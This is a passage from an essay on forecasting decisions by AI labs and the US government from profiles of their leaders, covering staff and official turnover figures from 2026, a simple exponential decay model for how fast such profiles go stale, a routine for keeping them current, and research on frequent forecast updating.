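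For government, Brookings' *Tracking turnover in the second Trump administration* (2026) covers the cabinet and the most senior White House staff up to 17 June 2026. Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* covers political appointees who don't need Senate approval. The last column below converts each figure to the share of people who leave each year, assuming a steady rate. For example, OpenAI kept 67% of its hires for two years, and √0.67 is 0.82, so it lost about 18% a year.

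| Group | What the source found | Share leaving per year |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 chief executives | 10–13% of companies appoint a new one each year | 10–13% |
| Anthropic staff | 80% remain after two years | 11% |
| Google DeepMind staff | 78% remain after two years | 12% |
| OpenAI staff | 67% remain after two years | 18% |
| Meta staff | 64% remain after two years | 20% |
| Trump's cabinet | 20% turnover in 17 months | 15% |
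| Trump's appointees without Senate approval | 24.6% left in 18 months | 17% |
| The same group at the Commerce Department | 32.4% left in 18 months | 23% |
| Senior White House staff | 37% turnover in 17 months | 28% |

The two rates for appointees are probably too low, because many of them joined partway through the 18 months. Nearly half of those who left had served less than a year. Brookings also counts promotions as turnover. Washington Examiner's *Trump White House sees high turnover rate in second term* (2026) reports that 22 of the 68 senior staff Brookings follows had left or been promoted by mid-April, and that an administration official criticised the measure. A forecaster should count promotions anyway, because someone else now holds the old post.

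Zeki Data has more recent figures comparing the labs' hires with their departures. Nolan reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios depend on how fast a company is hiring as well as how many people leave, and they exclude managers and executives, who make most release decisions.

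Counts of named leaders give a better idea of turnover at the top. Three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained in August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and two in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that three executives left within a month that summer: Altman's top deputy, the longtime chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that its departures get more scrutiny than other companies' and said "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant," as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits*.

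Anthropic's founders have stayed longer. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) describes two of the seven, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, as still holding senior posts in November 2026, five years after the company's founding.

Turnover was even faster among some US officials who work on AI. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then replaced him with Chris Fall before he had finished onboarding (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk reports that Fall resigned in July and Arvind Raman became acting director. The centre's director was worth profiling because it was one of the two agencies that rejected Anthropic's first fixes for Fable 5 in June, but a profile of Fall was useful for only three months.

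An official who leaves a post may keep their influence. David Sacks left his post as White House AI czar in March 2026 because his type of appointment allowed only 130 days of service (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He then persuaded Trump to delay the executive order on AI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. The final order gave the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, instead of 90.

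In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, but Sacks was still advising Trump (The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026)). An analyst who stopped following Sacks in March would have missed someone who helped shape the government's role in releases.

### A simple model of decay

A forecaster needs a rule for how much to trust a profile of a given age. If each of the five causes occurs at its own steady rate, and the yearly rates add up to r, the chance that the profile still holds after t years is exp(−rt). The profile's half-life, the time it takes for that chance to fall to 50%, is 0.69/r years.

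In an invented example, an analyst gives a chief executive these yearly rates:

- The person leaves: 0.1
- The decision moves to someone else: 0.3
- Beliefs change: 0.1
- Circumstances change: 0.3
- The person learns to manage observers: 0.2

The total is r = 1, so the half-life is 0.69 years, or about eight months. Suppose the profile, when new, implies an 80% chance that the company will release a model by some date, and the base rate is 40%. After eight months the profile is as likely to have failed as to hold, so the forecaster should average the two figures, which gives 60%. At other ages, the forecaster weights the 80% by the chance that the profile still holds and the 40% by the chance that it doesn't:

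| Age of profile | Chance it still holds | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 80% |
| 4 months | 72% | 69% |
| 8 months | 50% | 60% |
| 1 year | 37% | 55% |
| 2 years | 14% | 45% |

If the model is right, averaging the forecasts made with and without the profile improves accuracy. At eight months the true chance of a release is 60%, and a forecaster who says 60% will have an average Brier score of 0.24. A forecaster who still trusts the profile completely and says 80% will have a worse average score of 0.28, as will one who ignores the profile and says 40%.

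The rate at which profiles go out of date is hard to estimate. Chief executives leave at a rate of about 0.12 a year, so if departures were the only cause, a profile would have a half-life of nearly six years. The table of statements suggests much faster decay. Its seven statements held for a total of about 10.3 years, and six ended in a contrary decision, which gives a rate of 6 ÷ 10.3 = 0.58 a year and a half-life of about 14 months. This rate is probably too high for statements in general, because the table over-represents broken ones. Still, it suggests that a chief executive's profile usually goes out of date before that person leaves.

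The model assumes that the causes are independent, that their rates never change and that a failed profile forecasts only as well as the base rate. A failed profile can do worse if it points confidently the wrong way, as profiles of Bessent and Wiles would have done before the Fable 5 order. The model also applies only while the forecaster doesn't know whether the profile has failed. Once the chief executive has resigned, the forecaster has no reason to average over the two possibilities and should start a new profile.

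Steady rates are the least realistic assumption, because failures cluster around crises and takeovers. The last two of Musk's 11 co-founders at xAI had reportedly left by 28 March 2026, weeks after SpaceX bought the company (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026). Musk explained that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). At Google, Hassabis announced his change of role on the same afternoon that chief scientist Jeff Dean and several senior researchers left to found a startup.

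Clustering can make the model wrong almost all the time even if its average rate is right. Suppose r is 0.25 in four years out of five and 4 in the fifth, when there is a crisis, so the average is still 1. After eight months, the profile has an 85% chance of still holding in a quiet year and a 7% chance in a crisis year. The right forecasts would be 74% and 43%, but the model gives 60% in both cases, which is much too low in the quiet year and much too high in the crisis year.

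### Keeping a profile current

Even people who maintain such records for a living can leave old claims in place. The Information publishes a chart of more than 30 people with power at OpenAI. In the 26 March 2026 version (*OpenAI*), Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy wrote that Brockman spent most of his time writing code. A week later he took over the company's product organisation, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). The 16 July version (Palazzolo, *OpenAI*) still included the sentence about code. The claim may still have been true, but readers couldn't tell from the chart's date when anyone had last checked it.

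An analyst can avoid most such problems with a routine:

1. Date every claim separately, with the day the person spoke or acted and the day someone last checked it.
2. Keep statements apart from decisions. Amodei's essay of September 2026 belongs in one list and the launch of Opus 5.5 ten days later in the other.
3. Write down in advance what would overturn each claim.
4. Review the whole profile after named events, such as a change of job, a takeover, a share sale, a new law or a serious safety incident. Review it every few months as well, because no announcement accompanies a change of belief.
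5. Write each forecast as a probability with a deadline, next to a forecast from the base rate alone, and score both when the deadline passes.

Three entries might look like this in December 2026:

| Claim | Kind and date | What would overturn it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models | Decisions, January 2025 to October 2026 | A main model launched without weights | When V4.1-Pro launches or China's export rules become final |
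| Anthropic holds some models back for a limited time | Decisions, 2022 and 2026 | A pause that lasts more than a year | When general releases resume |
| Clayton opposes a pause in AI development | Statement, September 2026 | Support for a binding limit on training or release | After any new executive order on AI |

The last entry draws on a television interview described in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). It needs to be reviewed first, because Clayton gave the interview before he took charge of the task force and has no recorded decisions in that role yet.

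Much of this routine follows published guidance for American intelligence analysts. *Intelligence Community Directive 203*, which sets their analytic standards, requires them to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, express uncertainty and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) recommends listing the assumptions behind a judgement and the observable signs that a situation is changing. Analysts who write those signs down beforehand will find it harder to explain away an event that contradicts their judgement. Post could still do so after Saddam Hussein stayed in Kuwait.

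The directive also lets analysts express probability in words, and "likely" covers 55% to 80%. In the invented example, an analyst could keep writing "likely" for almost a year while the forecast fell from 80% to 55%, a decline that numerical probabilities would show.

### Whether frequent updating improves forecasts

The best evidence on updating forecasts comes from a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) analysed more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and by small amounts. Less skilled ones tended to repeat their first judgement or to make rare, large changes.

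This doesn't prove that any given forecaster would improve by updating more often. The frequent updaters also looked up more information and scored higher on open-mindedness, either of which could explain part of their accuracy. The tournament also scored forecasts for every day a question was open, so leaving an outdated forecast in place hurt a forecaster's score each day. Small changes suit ordinary news, but an analyst may have to make a large one after a takeover or a change of chief executive.

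The study's questions were about events, so it didn't test whether updating a profile of a person improves forecasts of that person's decisions. An analyst can find out only by scoring their own forecasts, which takes many questions when the profile adds little. In the first worked example, moving the forecast from 40% to 57% improved the score by only about 0.03 per question on average, while luck moves the result of a single question by about 0.17. It would take about 140 independent questions for the average gain to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. If a profile correctly moved forecasts from 40% to 80%, about 16 questions would be enough.

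No chief executive makes 140 major release decisions before a profile goes out of date, so an analyst has to pool scores across many leaders and include smaller decisions about prices, licences and partner access. The analyst could use the pooled scores to test whether the profiling method works, but not whether any one leader's profile is still accurate.
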